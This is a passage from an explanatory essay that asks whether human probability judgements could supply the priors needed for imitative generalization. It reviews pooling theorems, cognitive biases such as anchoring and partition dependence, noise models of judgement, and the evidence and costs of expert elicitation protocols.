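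With 1,000 comparisons per quantity, the new method at least halved the old method's Wasserstein error on five targets with two to four dimensions. At 16 dimensions, it reduced the error only from 5.5 to 5.0, and on one 10-dimensional target the full version did worse than the old method by a second measure of accuracy. The authors do not expect reliable results from fewer than about 100 comparisons per quantity without careful tuning. They also warn that sharp estimates are nearly impossible when the belief occupies only a small part of the space the options are drawn from. The correction formula assumes that the type and amount of noise are known, so it does not solve the problem of scale.

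Neither method has been tested on people. The experts in both papers were either simulations, most of which followed the assumed noise model, or the same language model. Both methods also deal with hypotheses that are short lists of numbers, which would suit the part of a background model that consists of estimates. At 1,000 comparisons per quantity and 30 seconds per comparison, eliciting one person's belief about 16 quantities would take about 133 hours, which is tedious but feasible. However, a page of forecasting rules is not a short list of numbers, and nobody has shown how many comparisons it would take to learn a prior over such pages.

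### Combining several people's priors

A project of this size would need many judges, and they would disagree. Pooling uses a formula to combine their probabilities into one, and the two most common formulas are the linear pool and the logarithmic pool. A linear pool takes a weighted average of the probabilities, so if two people with equal weight say 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 0.5. A logarithmic pool takes a weighted average of the logs of the probabilities, converts the results back from logs, and rescales them to add up to one. It also gives 0.5 in this case.

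The two diverge once data arrive. Suppose the data are nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false.

| | Before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Second person | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Linear pool of the two | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Logarithmic pool of the two | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Pooling the priors first and then updating the resulting 0.50 gives 0.90. The result of linear pooling therefore depends on whether people pool before or after they see the data, unlike the result of logarithmic pooling. The linear pool goes wrong because it keeps the weights equal after the data arrive. If the data have probability 0.9 when the hypothesis is true and 0.1 when it is false, the first person gave them a probability of 0.82 in advance and the second 0.18. Weighting the two posteriors by these figures brings their average to 0.90 as well.

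The logarithmic pool is also flawed, because its result depends on how finely the alternatives are divided. Suppose two people both give hypothesis A a probability of 0.5. The first divides the rest into 0.4 for B and 0.1 for C, and the second does the reverse. The logarithmic pool then gives A 0.56, but it would give 0.5 if B and C were a single option. Also, if one person gives a hypothesis zero probability, its pooled probability is zero whatever the others think.

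McConway proved in 1981 that, with at least three possibilities, a pooling formula whose answers don't depend on how the alternatives are divided must be linear, provided it gives zero probability to anything that everyone gives zero. But with fixed weights, linear pooling before updating always gives the same result as pooling afterward only if one person has all the weight. So the only formula with both properties copies one person and ignores everyone else.

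Pooling can also create dependence between statements that everyone considers independent. Suppose one person gives each of two unrelated statements 0.9 and another gives each of them 0.1. Their probabilities for both statements together are 0.81 and 0.01. The linear pool gives each statement 0.5 and the pair 0.41, but if the statements were independent, the pair would get 0.25. The result therefore depends on whether the probabilities are pooled before or after they are multiplied, and the gap compounds in a long background model. The logarithmic pool avoids the problem in this case, but Genest and Wagner showed in 1987 that, under fairly mild conditions and with at least five possibilities, the only pooling rules that preserve every independence the group agrees on are those that copy one person.

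These theorems don't establish which compromise is best, and how well different weights work in practice is an empirical question. In imitative generalization, though, someone could easily make the choice by accident, because a surrogate that learns from many people's answers is a kind of pool. If training minimizes the squared error in the predicted probabilities, the surrogate will learn their average, which is a linear pool. If it minimizes the squared error in the predicted log probabilities, the surrogate will learn the average of the logs, which is a logarithmic pool without the rescaling. When half the judges give a background model a probability of 1 in 100 and the other half 1 in 10,000, the first surrogate will output about 1 in 200 and the second 1 in 1,000. With probabilities as small as those in Shah's imagined debate, the first surrogate's output would depend almost entirely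 on the judges who gave the highest probabilities, while a few judges who gave very low ones could greatly lower the second's.

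## Laboratory experiments on how people state probabilities

Combining small judgements would be hard even if each were exact, and in experiments the probabilities people state are far from exact. They change with the numbers people have just seen, the way the question divides up the possibilities, and the scale used for the answer. They also vary when the same question is asked again. Random variation would mostly cancel out over thousands of judges, but many of these effects bias nearly everyone in the same direction, and a surrogate trained on the answers would reproduce that bias.

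### Anchoring

In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who started much of this research, described an experiment with a rigged wheel of fortune. They spun the wheel in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number where it stopped. Participants then estimated the percentage. Those who had seen a larger number gave higher estimates, even though they had watched the number come from a wheel. This effect of a previously seen number on a later numerical estimate is called anchoring.

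Later work has mostly confirmed the effect. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated several anchoring questions in samples from different countries and found strong effects on all of them. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), combined 2,601 effect sizes and found an average of 0.825 standard deviations. At that size, the average person given a high anchor makes a higher estimate than about 80% of people given a low one. The effect stays large after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell things and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had suggested.

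The average combines studies with very different results. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports that anchoring is weaker or absent when the number comes from a random source, measures something else, or is seen only by chance. So the wheel of fortune is not a typical case. The numbers in a background model would be relevant and about the same quantity people are estimating, and those conditions don't weaken anchoring.

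The same meta-analysis found smaller effects when people had incentives to be accurate or when researchers used techniques meant to reduce the bias. A warning alone may not be enough. In 2022, Röseler and colleagues repeated an experiment by Epley and Gilovich and found that a warning made no difference. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues combined experiments on numerical decisions in law and found weak evidence that legal expertise changes the size of the effect, but most of their tests of such factors were not significant. A project also could not easily select people who resist anchors. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* found that most tests of individual susceptibility had very low reliability, so a person's score on one question is a poor guide to their score on the next.

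In imitative generalization, anchoring would mainly distort how people judge plausibility and write hypotheses. Someone judging whether a reproduction number of 2.5 is plausible for a disease has just read "2.5", and someone editing a candidate background model starts from the numbers already in it. The search produces many of those numbers, so people's answers would lean towards values it had already produced. Anchoring affects conditional judgements less, because the numbers in Z are supposed to influence those judgements.

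### How a question divides the possibilities

Fox and Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that the probability people state can shift with how a question divides up the possibilities, an effect psychologists call partition dependence. Asking how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day next week brings two possibilities to mind, that it will be or it won't, while asking how likely the week's hottest day is to be Sunday brings seven. Someone who knows nothing about the weather might start from 1/2 in the first case and 1/7 in the second, though the two questions ask the same thing.

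Their groups had 20 to 74 people. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans, randomly assigning them to one wording or the other. In the job question, participants first read part of a recommendation letter for the candidate, so they had information besides the wording.

| Event | Equal share, two-way wording | Mean answer | Equal share, many-way wording | Mean answer |
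|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% | 31.9% | 14% | 26.7% |
| Sports result | 50% | 27.7% | 14% | 25.1% |
| One stock out of 30 rises most | 50% | 19.8% | 3% | 18.0% |
| Weather event covering five cases of seven | 50% | 56.8% | 71% | 66.9% |
| Candidate gets the job offer | 50% | 59.9% | 10% | 47.5% |

Every mean moved in the predicted direction, but the gaps were smaller than in the original 2003 studies. They ranged from 0.08 to 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 to 0.87 originally. The gap for the stock was small enough that it could be due to chance, and the evidence for the sports result depended on which statistical test was used.

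Decision analysts face the same problem when they ask experts to spread probability over a list of events. Fox and Clemen found in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that the answers lean towards equal probabilities for whatever events the analyst lists. They suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found in two studies that the effect persists when people can give a range instead of a single number.

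This matters most for conditional judgements. Comparisons between items of data require the probabilities of all possible answers to sum to one. Ensuring that they do requires a list of those answers, and the list itself changes the probabilities people state.

In the example of the husky on grass, labellers' probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01 favoured the wolf description 95 to 1. Suppose each stated probability is a weighted average, with four-fifths of the weight on the labeller's belief and one-fifth on an equal split among the options. If the only options are "husky" and "not husky", the two answers become 0.86 and 0.108, and the picture favours the wolf description only 8 to 1. With a list of 120 breeds, the ratio is about 79 to 1. The one-fifth weight is invented, but any such weight makes the strength of the evidence depend on the number of options listed.

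Barnes's preference for choices over numbers might help here. In one of the 2003 studies, participants chose between two options instead of stating a probability. Under the two-way wording, 23% chose the riskier option, compared with 11% under the many-way wording. In Ding and Feldman's replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, so the effect had disappeared. It is unclear whether the format or the topic explains this, because the choice was about a stock, much like the one question where the numerical answers also hardly changed.

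### Percentages, odds and dates

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its tournament on threats to humanity, which is described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). When people answered in percentages, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample saw ten examples of known chances, including a coin flip (1 in 2) and death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and then filled in X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median was 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% in percentages and 1 in 30 million in the 1-in-X format.

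Estimates in the two formats differ by a factor of 750,000 for extinction in general and 600,000 for extinction caused by AI. Both gaps are more than 13 nats in log probability, compared with 4.6 nats for the hundredfold difference in prior between the wolf and snow descriptions.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from using odds. The follow-up also added the list of examples, several of them very small, which could have acted as anchors. Percentages may also anchor people, since the ones they see in daily life mostly lie between 1 and 99. Specialists and practised forecasters would probably answer more consistently, but the comparison covered only the public. Whatever the cause, most background models would have a tiny prior, and the survey provides no way to choose between the two answers it got for tiny probabilities.

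Wording can matter to specialists too. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about two similar milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" means AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, full automation should be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which researchers gave full automation a 50% chance within 122 years and expected the task-based milestone decades sooner. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the estimate for the task-based milestone was 2047, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, and the estimate for full automation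 was again decades later. Different researchers answered the two questions, so individuals did not necessarily contradict themselves. But the questions were assigned at random, so such large gaps should not appear if people's answers follow from a settled view.

The 2016 survey also asked about timing in two ways. Some questions asked for the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached, and others asked for the chance that it would be reached within 10, 25 or 50 years. Both describe the same curve of probability against time, but respondents did not treat them as equivalent. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* notes that earlier research gives no clear guidance on which version is more accurate.

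Format can also change what people think about before they answer. *The Estimation of Subjective Probabilities via Categorical Judgments of Uncertainty* (Zimmer, 2013) reports an experiment on real-life predictions in which people who had to forecast in numbers used only the numerical parts of their knowledge, while those who forecast in words used both verbal and numerical knowledge. This is a problem for asking people to judge plausibility in numbers, because much of what makes a background model believable or absurd is not numerical, including what makes people object to the snow description of a husky.

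The layout of an answer sheet can affect the probabilities people state. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project that needed several thousand conditional probabilities about oesophageal cancer from medical experts. The experts marked all their answers for one variable on a single line from 0 to 1, and seemed to space the marks so that they looked neat. A labeller who scores a batch of background models on one screen could easily space the scores the same way.

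### Stated priors that people do not use

Most experiments ask for a single number, which can hide differences in the beliefs behind it. Two people may both expect a third of the chips in a bag to be red, one because they think the bag is nearly all one colour and the other because they think the mix is fairly even. After seeing one red chip drawn, the first person should raise their estimate to above 70%, but the second should raise theirs only to 43%.

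In *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) asked people to draw whole distributions. Participants saw a picture of a bag of red and blue chips and adjusted eleven bars, one for each possible share of red from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They then saw four red chips and one blue chip, and drew the distribution again. From the two drawings, the researchers estimated β, the weight each person gave to the prior they had drawn (the remaining weight went to a flat prior), and γ, the weight they gave to the chips. A perfect Bayesian has β = 1 and γ = 1. A low β is base-rate neglect, and a γ below 1 is conservatism, or updating too little on evidence.

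Of the 107 people who drew a prior in the first experiment, 51% gave it almost no weight (β below 0.1) and 18% gave it close to full weight (β above 0.9). About half were conservative, meaning they gave the evidence too little weight. Neglecting the prior showed no clear relation to conservatism. A control group that skipped drawing a prior gave very similar answers after seeing the chips, so drawing one had little effect on what people drew later.

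People did somewhat better when they received a prior than when they had to supply one. In the third experiment, one group saw a drawing that matched the average prior from the first experiment, while another group drew their own. In the group that received the prior, 26% ignored it and 41% gave it nearly full weight. In the group that drew their own, 44% ignored it and 23% gave it nearly full weight.

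These results are partly reassuring for imitative generalization, because a formula combines the prior with the large body of data, so people's errors in updating don't enter the sum. But the formula gives the stated prior its full weight, and many people in these experiments did not. Howe and colleagues leave the reason open. People may have been less sure than their drawings suggested, or they may have found it easier to reason from a flat prior. If they were less sure, the scheme would be using a prior that overstated their confidence.

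The results are also weak evidence that people may have trouble with the steps where they must take a background model as true. In the second experiment, 121 people saw a sharply peaked prior, supposedly from an earlier participant who had done the task several times. After the five chips, 39% ignored the prior and only 3% gave it nearly full weight. Howe and colleagues did not tell participants to assume the prior was correct. Labellers in the scheme would be told to, and with clear instructions they might do much better.

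### Detailed stories and repeated questions

In the best-known violation of probability theory, the conjunction fallacy, people rate two things together as more probable than one of them alone. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described an imaginary woman called Linda as a former student activist and asked people how probable various statements about her were. Most rated "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". The longer statement can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

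In the same work, Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and how many would have "n" as their sixth letter. People gave a higher number for "ing" because those words come to mind more easily, even though every such word also has "n" as its sixth letter.

The conjunction fallacy is the effect most relevant to Prior(Z), because a background model is a very long conjunction. People commit it when they rank statements as well as when they give numbers, so asking for comparisons does not prevent it. A labeller who sees a bare hypothesis next to the same hypothesis with a vivid mechanism added may well pick the longer one as more probable. Splitting Z into single statements avoids the fallacy, but brings back the problem of how to recombine statements that depend on one another.

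Linda's case shows a bias that many people share, but the same person can also give different answers to the same question. In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues analysed four experiments, each with 59 to 111 participants who answered every question three times. The questions were about the weather on a random day in England in three experiments, and about future events, such as an early general election, in the fourth.

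Answers varied most in the middle of the scale. The curves that Sundh and colleagues fitted imply that when a person's answers average 50%, the standard deviation is between 17 and 26 percentage points, depending on the experiment. Someone who says 50% could easily say 30% or 70% later in the same session. An analyst would need roughly 75 to 170 answers to the same question to bring the standard deviation of their average down to 2 points, and the person would have to think afresh each time instead of remembering their last answer.

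Random errors in conditional judgements mostly mean that more answers are needed, because the errors shrink when a surrogate learns from many answers. They do more harm to plausibility judgements, because the search favours background models that people happened to overrate. Near 50%, the noise in a single answer is about 0.35 to 0.5 nats, less than the 1 nat in the earlier example of a search over a million candidates. But few background models would have probabilities near 50%, and an error of the same number of percentage points is many more nats when the probability is small.

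### Two theories of coherent belief

Psychologists disagree about what causes these errors. Some theorize that people's underlying probabilities are coherent and that the process of reporting distorts them. On this account, a person judges the chance of rain by recalling or imagining a few similar days and counting the wet ones.

"Probability theory plus noise", a model by Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, puts the distortion in the counting. People misread each day with some small probability d, so that a few dry days count as wet and a few wet days as dry. If the underlying probability is P, the average answer is

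(1 − 2d)P + d.

This pulls every answer towards 50%, so an event with no chance at all gets an average of d.

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) proposes an alternative in which people count correctly but, because they have so few cases, hedge by moving their estimates toward 1/2. They add b imaginary wet days and b imaginary dry days, so an estimate based on S wet days out of N becomes (S + b)/(N + 2b). With b = 1, a person who can recall only one day, a wet one, puts the chance of a wet day at 2/3 instead of 1. The average answer follows the same formula as before, with d = b/(N + 2b). In this model, incoherence is a side effect of a hedge that makes estimates more accurate on average.

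Both theories predict which rules of probability people will break and which they will keep. People should keep the rule that the probability of A plus the probability of B equals the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A or B", because d appears twice on each side and cancels. In *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), Costello and Watts collected such judgements about pairs of weather events from 68 students, and the two sides were equal on average. When one side has more terms than the other, d should not cancel. For example, if an analyst splits an event in two, the stated probabilities of the parts should add up to d more than that of the whole. O'Hagan's trainees showed a similar pattern in their judgements of China's medal total, though partition dependence explains that result just as well.

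Explaining the conjunction fallacy requires the further assumption that conjunctions are harder to judge and so have a larger d. Suppose d is 0.08 for single events and 0.13 for conjunctions, and a person's underlying probabilities are 0.05 for "bank teller" and 0.04 for "feminist bank teller". The average answers are then 0.12 and 0.16, so the conjunction is rated more likely even though the underlying probabilities are in the correct order.

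The two theories differ on conditional judgements. Under probability theory plus noise, people recall cases and select those that seem to meet the condition, but they may misread both the condition and the event. When the condition is very rare, nearly all the selected cases are misreadings. Suppose a background model has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and an answer has a probability of 0.95 if the model is true and 0.05 overall. With d = 0.08, people asked for the answer's probability given the model would on average state 0.12, almost exactly what they would state without the condition. The Bayesian sampler predicts 0.88 because it assumes that people imagine only cases where the condition holds. Imitative generalization needs conditional judgements about improbable background models, so it needs something like the Bayesian sampler to be true.

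The evidence favours the sampler, with some reservations. In two experiments with weather events chosen to separate the theories, Zhu and colleagues found that the sampler predicted average conditional judgements better. Sundh and colleagues point out that a small change to the noise theory would make its predictions match the sampler's, so they looked at the variation between repeated answers. If people misread cases, their answers should keep varying until the average reaches 0 or 1. If they hedge after counting, the variation should disappear earlier, because a person who recalls no wet days always gives the same hedged answer. All four experiments showed the pattern that hedging predicts, with N between about 3 and 7 and d between 0.04 and 0.08. For most individual participants, the pattern was too weak to be statistically significant.

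### What would be left to recover

If either theory is right, a faithful prior exists and an analyst could recover it from the average answer using P = (average answer − d)/(1 − 2d). This should work well for mid-range probabilities, but imitative generalization needs very small ones, where very different beliefs produce nearly the same average answer. With d = 0.08, the husky example's priors of 1 in 50 for the wolf description and 1 in 5,000 for the snow description would produce average answers of 9.7% and 8.0%, reducing a hundredfold difference to a factor of 1.2.

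To undo this, an analyst has to know d very precisely. If d is 0.08 and the analyst uses 0.041, the figure from the experiment on future events, the estimated prior for the snow description is about 4%, more than 200 times too high. Under the Bayesian sampler, a person who draws three cases per answer would draw one that fits the snow description about once in 1,700 answers. The rest of the time, they would give the same answer as for something impossible, so direct questions are almost useless for measuring this belief, even though the person holds it.

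The rival view is that people form many probabilities only when asked for them. Phillips's account, in which people translate a feeling of uncertainty into a number, is close to this view. So is Fox and Clemen's suggestion that people start by assigning equal probability to each option they are shown. If people construct the number from the question, then two wordings produce two different priors rather than two imprecise measurements of the same one, and whoever writes the questionnaire partly chooses which prior is elicited.

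The distortion theories explain the percentages in the extinction survey surprisingly well. With d around 0.04 or 0.05, people who think extinction has practically no chance would still say 4% or 5% on average, and the median answer was 5%. The theories do not explain the odds, because nobody can get 1 in 15 million by counting cases in a mental sample of three to seven. The respondents must have done something else, most likely placing extinction on the list of examples, somewhere below lightning. Doing so is much closer to constructing an answer than to reporting one, though the constructed answer may still have expressed their beliefs better than the percentage did.

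*Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty* (Quillien, Bramley and Lucas, 2025) offers a third reading, in which people have a coherent belief but answer a different question about it from the one asked. For example, someone might give Germany a 45% chance of winning the World Cup, France 40%, Brazil 10% and Italy 5%. "Germany or Italy" is more likely to be right than "Germany", yet it seems a worse guess because it suggests that Italy has a better chance than France. Quillien and colleagues argue that a guess is often a compressed summary of the whole set of probabilities, and in four experiments their models accurately predicted how people make and interpret guesses. They suggest, more tentatively, that the conjunction fallacy arises because "feminist bank teller" sums up what a person believes about Linda better than "bank teller" does. A labeller might likewise pick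 the more detailed of two background models because it is the better summary, and a surrogate would record that choice as a higher prior.

These views call for different remedies. If reports are noisy or hedged, more answers to the same question and a good estimate of d help. If people are summarizing, the remedy is to clarify what the question means, perhaps by having them bet on it. If people construct the number on the spot, collecting ten thousand answers to one wording would only measure the effect of that wording more precisely. A project would instead have to ask in several formats and see which differences between background models persist across them.

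## Elicitation protocols and what they cost

Health economists, engineers and food-safety agencies need experts' probabilities for real decisions, so they have had to deal with anchoring, overconfidence and partition dependence. They use elicitation protocols, which are fixed sequences of steps for turning experts' knowledge into a probability distribution. Many of the steps are meant to counter a particular bias. The protocols' value for imitative generalization depends on whether they work and how much time each judgement takes.

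### One quantity under SHELF

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is a protocol built around a discussion among experts. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan, one of its developers, describes how experts estimated one quantity at a workshop in July 2014. The UK Department of Health was planning its workforce for 2035 and wanted to know how many long-term conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, people aged 85 and over would have by then. The five experts were a statistician, a director of public health, a health service officer, a policy analyst and an epidemiologist.

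In SHELF, the organisers compile the relevant evidence into a dossier before the workshop, and the experts read a draft and add what is missing. The dossier is meant to counter availability bias, the tendency to judge things more probable when examples come easily to mind. The experts spent the morning on training, a practice elicitation and a review of the dossier, so work on this quantity didn't start until 14:15. They first agreed on its exact definition, the percentage change in the number of long-term conditions per thousand people in the age group.

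Each expert then wrote down some numbers in private.

1. A lower and an upper bound, chosen so that a true value outside them would be very surprising. The facilitator, who runs the session, asks experts to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside their range. If they would believe the report, the range is too narrow.
2. A median, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below.
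3. Two quartiles, which divide each half of the distribution into two equally likely parts.

The facilitator suggests no numbers at this stage because the expert could anchor on them. The expert may still anchor on their own upper and lower bounds, but these pull the median in opposite directions.

Next, the facilitator showed the group everyone's numbers, with a curve fitted to each person's, and the experts explained their disagreements. The facilitator's job here is to draw out quiet members, cut off repetition and watch for groupthink, in which a group becomes overconfident because it is trying to agree.

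SHELF has the experts agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing them all. Their own beliefs can still differ, as they usually do after such a discussion. The facilitator picks three values, and the group agrees on the observer's probability that the quantity lies above or below each one. For an increase of more than 4%, this group settled on 0.2, although only one expert had privately given it less than 0.25. The facilitator questioned the figure, and the experts had reasons for keeping it.

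Finally, the software fitted a standard curve to the three probabilities. The group rejected the first curve because it was symmetrical and chose a lopsided one. The facilitator pointed out that it ruled out any fall of more than 2%, and the experts decided this was acceptable.

In O'Hagan's experience, experts have never failed to agree on the observer's distribution. This conveniently gives one answer from five people, but the observer is hypothetical, so the answer isn't a real person's belief. That is a fidelity problem for a scheme meant to generalize from human beliefs.

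### How the other protocols differ

Writing for ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) compared SHELF with four other protocols in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*. The protocols differ mainly in how much experts talk to each other and in who or what produces the final answer.

| Protocol | Usual number of experts | Contact between experts | Questions | Route to one answer |
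|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | 4–8 | Open discussion with a facilitator | Bounds, then median and quartiles | Agreement on an impartial observer's view |
| Cooke's classical model | 4–8, sometimes more | None while judging | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | Pool weighted by score on seed questions |
| IDEA | 10–20 | Discussion between two private rounds | Bounds, best guess, confidence | Average of the second-round answers |
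| Modified Delphi | 4–8, sometimes more | Anonymous summaries between rounds | Bounds, then median and quartiles | Pool, usually with equal weights |
| Medical Research Council reference protocol | At least 5 | Optional, after private answers | Bounds, then quartiles or counters in bins | Linear pool with equal weights |

Cooke's model guards against overconfidence after the experts have answered, by giving less weight to those who do badly on seed questions. One project on antibiotic resistance, for example, used past resistance rates as seed questions for forecasts of future rates.

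The distinctive feature of the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a four-step question, which Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the first two. An analyst then stretches or shrinks all the ranges to a common confidence level. For example, if someone gives a range of 30 to 60 with a best guess of 40 and 60% confidence, the analyst gets an 80% range by multiplying the distances from the best guess by 80/60, which gives about 27 to 67. For the probability of a single event, which is closer to a plausibility judgement, experts give only the lowest probability, the highest and a best guess.

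IDEA's discussion is for sharing evidence and clearing up misunderstandings, and the experts don't have to agree. Hemming and colleagues give an example in which a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef. The first-round average was 10.16 because one expert's best guess was far higher than the others, which were all 0.5 or lower. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. A median would also have limited the outlier's effect, without any discussion, but it would not have shown whether the expert had a good reason for the high guess.

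In the European Food Safety Authority's modified Delphi method, experts see only anonymous summaries of each other's answers, which keeps strong personalities from dominating. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) sets out a reference protocol that starts with private judgements, allows group sessions afterwards, and preserves disagreement between experts. *Pain score distribution*, a study of elbow surgery, followed this protocol and required surgeons to commit to both one-to-one sessions and a group session.

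Soares and colleagues point out a weakness in each approach. Consensus can make the final distribution too narrow, weights based on seed questions can favour experts who are informed but biased, and a lack of discussion may make complex questions harder. They suggest simpler methods, such as those in the reference protocol, when there are many quantities to elicit or the quantities are difficult.

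*Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, a systematic review, found that studies typically started from SHELF but often modified it considerably. The protocol a study names is therefore only a rough guide to what its experts did.

### Steps that researchers have tested

Several protocols ask for bounds before a best guess, on the theory that this makes people think about extreme cases and keeps them from anchoring on their first answer. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) tested this in three online experiments with 550 people from the general public. Everyone answered questions such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head. Half gave their best guess first and half gave it last, after their bounds and confidence.

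The order made no difference to calibration. Best guesses were slightly more accurate when they came last, with an average error of 20 to 21 percentage points instead of about 22. They were more accurate in all nine comparisons, three per experiment, but only one difference was statistically significant. The order may therefore help a little, but it doesn't have the effect the protocols use it for. In earlier studies, Soll and Klayman found that the position of the best guess didn't matter, and Block and Harper found that giving it first improved calibration.

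The evidence is better for asking about the two bounds separately. Soll and Klayman (2004) found that people were less overconfident when they gave two separate bounds than when they gave a single range, although Hu and Simmons (2023) describe the improvement as slight. Mandel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people were less overconfident when they could choose the confidence level for their range than when they had to produce a range for a fixed level such as 90%. This supports the fourth step in IDEA. But experts who used the four-step question were still overconfident in a study quoted in Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence*, where only 68% of their 80% ranges contained the truth.

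SHELF's rule against suggesting numbers also has some support. O'Hagan asked roughly 180 people on training courses to estimate the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims in 2011, and the probability that they had more than 2 million. Those who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both, and this pattern held in nearly all ten courses.

In another small experiment, O'Hagan asked participants how long a taxi journey to Heathrow would take. Their upper limits averaged about 90 minutes, whether the first question asked for a time they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of. If people hear "95%" as "very likely", Cooke's outer percentiles are hard to interpret. SHELF uses quartiles to avoid this problem, but people may set them too far apart. Mandel and colleagues cite work by Budescu and Du in which people's 90% ranges were too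 narrow, their 70% ranges were about right and their 50% ranges, which run from the lower quartile to the upper, were too wide.

Another way to reduce overconfidence is to divide the whole range of possible values into intervals and ask for the probability of each. Haran had the same participants use this method, give 90% ranges, and give 5th and 95th percentiles. Dividing the whole range captured the truth significantly more often than the other two methods. But the SHELF guidance advises against its own version, in which experts place counters in bins, because people tend to spread the counters too evenly or make a neat shape. Both could be right, since partition dependence widens people's distributions, which may partly cancel their overconfidence.

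Bojke and colleagues used a simulation to compare two elicitation methods, counters in bins and quartiles. Seventy-two students, most of them undergraduates, ran an imaginary clinic, saw how many patients a pill helped, and then gave a distribution for its success rate. Because the students knew only what the simulation had shown them, the researchers could calculate the correct distribution. The two methods were about equally accurate, but under both, the students failed to adjust their uncertainty to the strength of the evidence. Their distributions were typically almost four times as wide as the correct ones when the evidence was strong, and about half as wide when it was weak.

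The evidence on feedback and discussion is mixed. In the same project, students could revise their answers after seeing an invented summary of other people's. Those who revised had started out no more or less accurate than those who didn't, so Bojke and colleagues doubt that repeated Delphi rounds do much good. But Hemming and colleagues cite evidence from a forecasting tournament that adding one discussion to a Delphi process made answers more accurate. Feedback may help only if people share the reasons for their answers.

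### Steps that rest on custom

For almost every choice of method, Bojke and colleagues found too little evidence to support a recommendation. They reviewed 16 sets of guidelines, which agreed on only a few points:

- break complicated quantities into simpler ones
- use five to ten experts
- make the experts' roles explicit
- try the exercise out first
- collect the experts' reasons
- combine their answers only after they have given them.

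Bojke and colleagues adopted advice as best practice where the guidelines agreed, which is sensible but doesn't mean the advice has been tested. Hemming and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on the number of experts, citing studies in which groups larger than 6 to 12 performed only slightly better.

The case for using an evidence dossier, facilitator challenges and an impartial observer rests mainly on practitioners' experience. The same is true of SHELF's advice to switch question formats between the private and group rounds, which is meant to stop experts haggling over their earlier numbers. These steps may well work, but a project that had to drop them to save time would have no good estimate of what it was losing.

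### What an exercise costs

The SHELF workshop produced three distributions in a day, one for each of three age groups. If the day lasted eight hours, that is 40 hours of expert time, or about 13 hours per distribution. Hemming and colleagues recommend asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face elicitation, to avoid tiring the experts. At that rate, with 10 to 20 experts and an eight-hour day, each group estimate would take 4 to 11 hours of expert time.

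The reference protocol can be much quicker. Its developers tried it on four general practitioners, who estimated how many patients with a wrong asthma diagnosis would return within a given time. The exercise covered 24 quantities, and each doctor finished in 45 to 90 minutes, working individually with a facilitator present or on the telephone.

| Exercise | Experts | Expert-hours in total | Group quantities | Quantities per expert-hour |
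|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF workshop, 2014 | 5 | 40 | 3 | 0.08 |
| IDEA at its recommended daily limit | 10–20 | 80–160 | 15–20 | 0.09–0.25 |
| Reference protocol, asthma trial | 4 | 4.25 | 24 | 5.6 |

The asthma figure makes the method look better than it is. Two of the doctors reused their answers about adults for some or all of the questions about children. One gave ranges but never placed the counters meant to show what lay within them. Another found the exercise repetitive and was not sure the answers reflected their own views. This is direct but very limited evidence that working quickly can make answers less faithful to what experts believe.

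Preparation takes much longer than asking the questions. The asthma exercise ran for seven months and took researchers about five and a half months of full-time work, or roughly a week per quantity. Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months to prepare an IDEA exercise, and another two to six weeks to run it with up to 30 questions. Some of this work stays the same however many questions there are, but the time spent writing and checking questions grows with their number.

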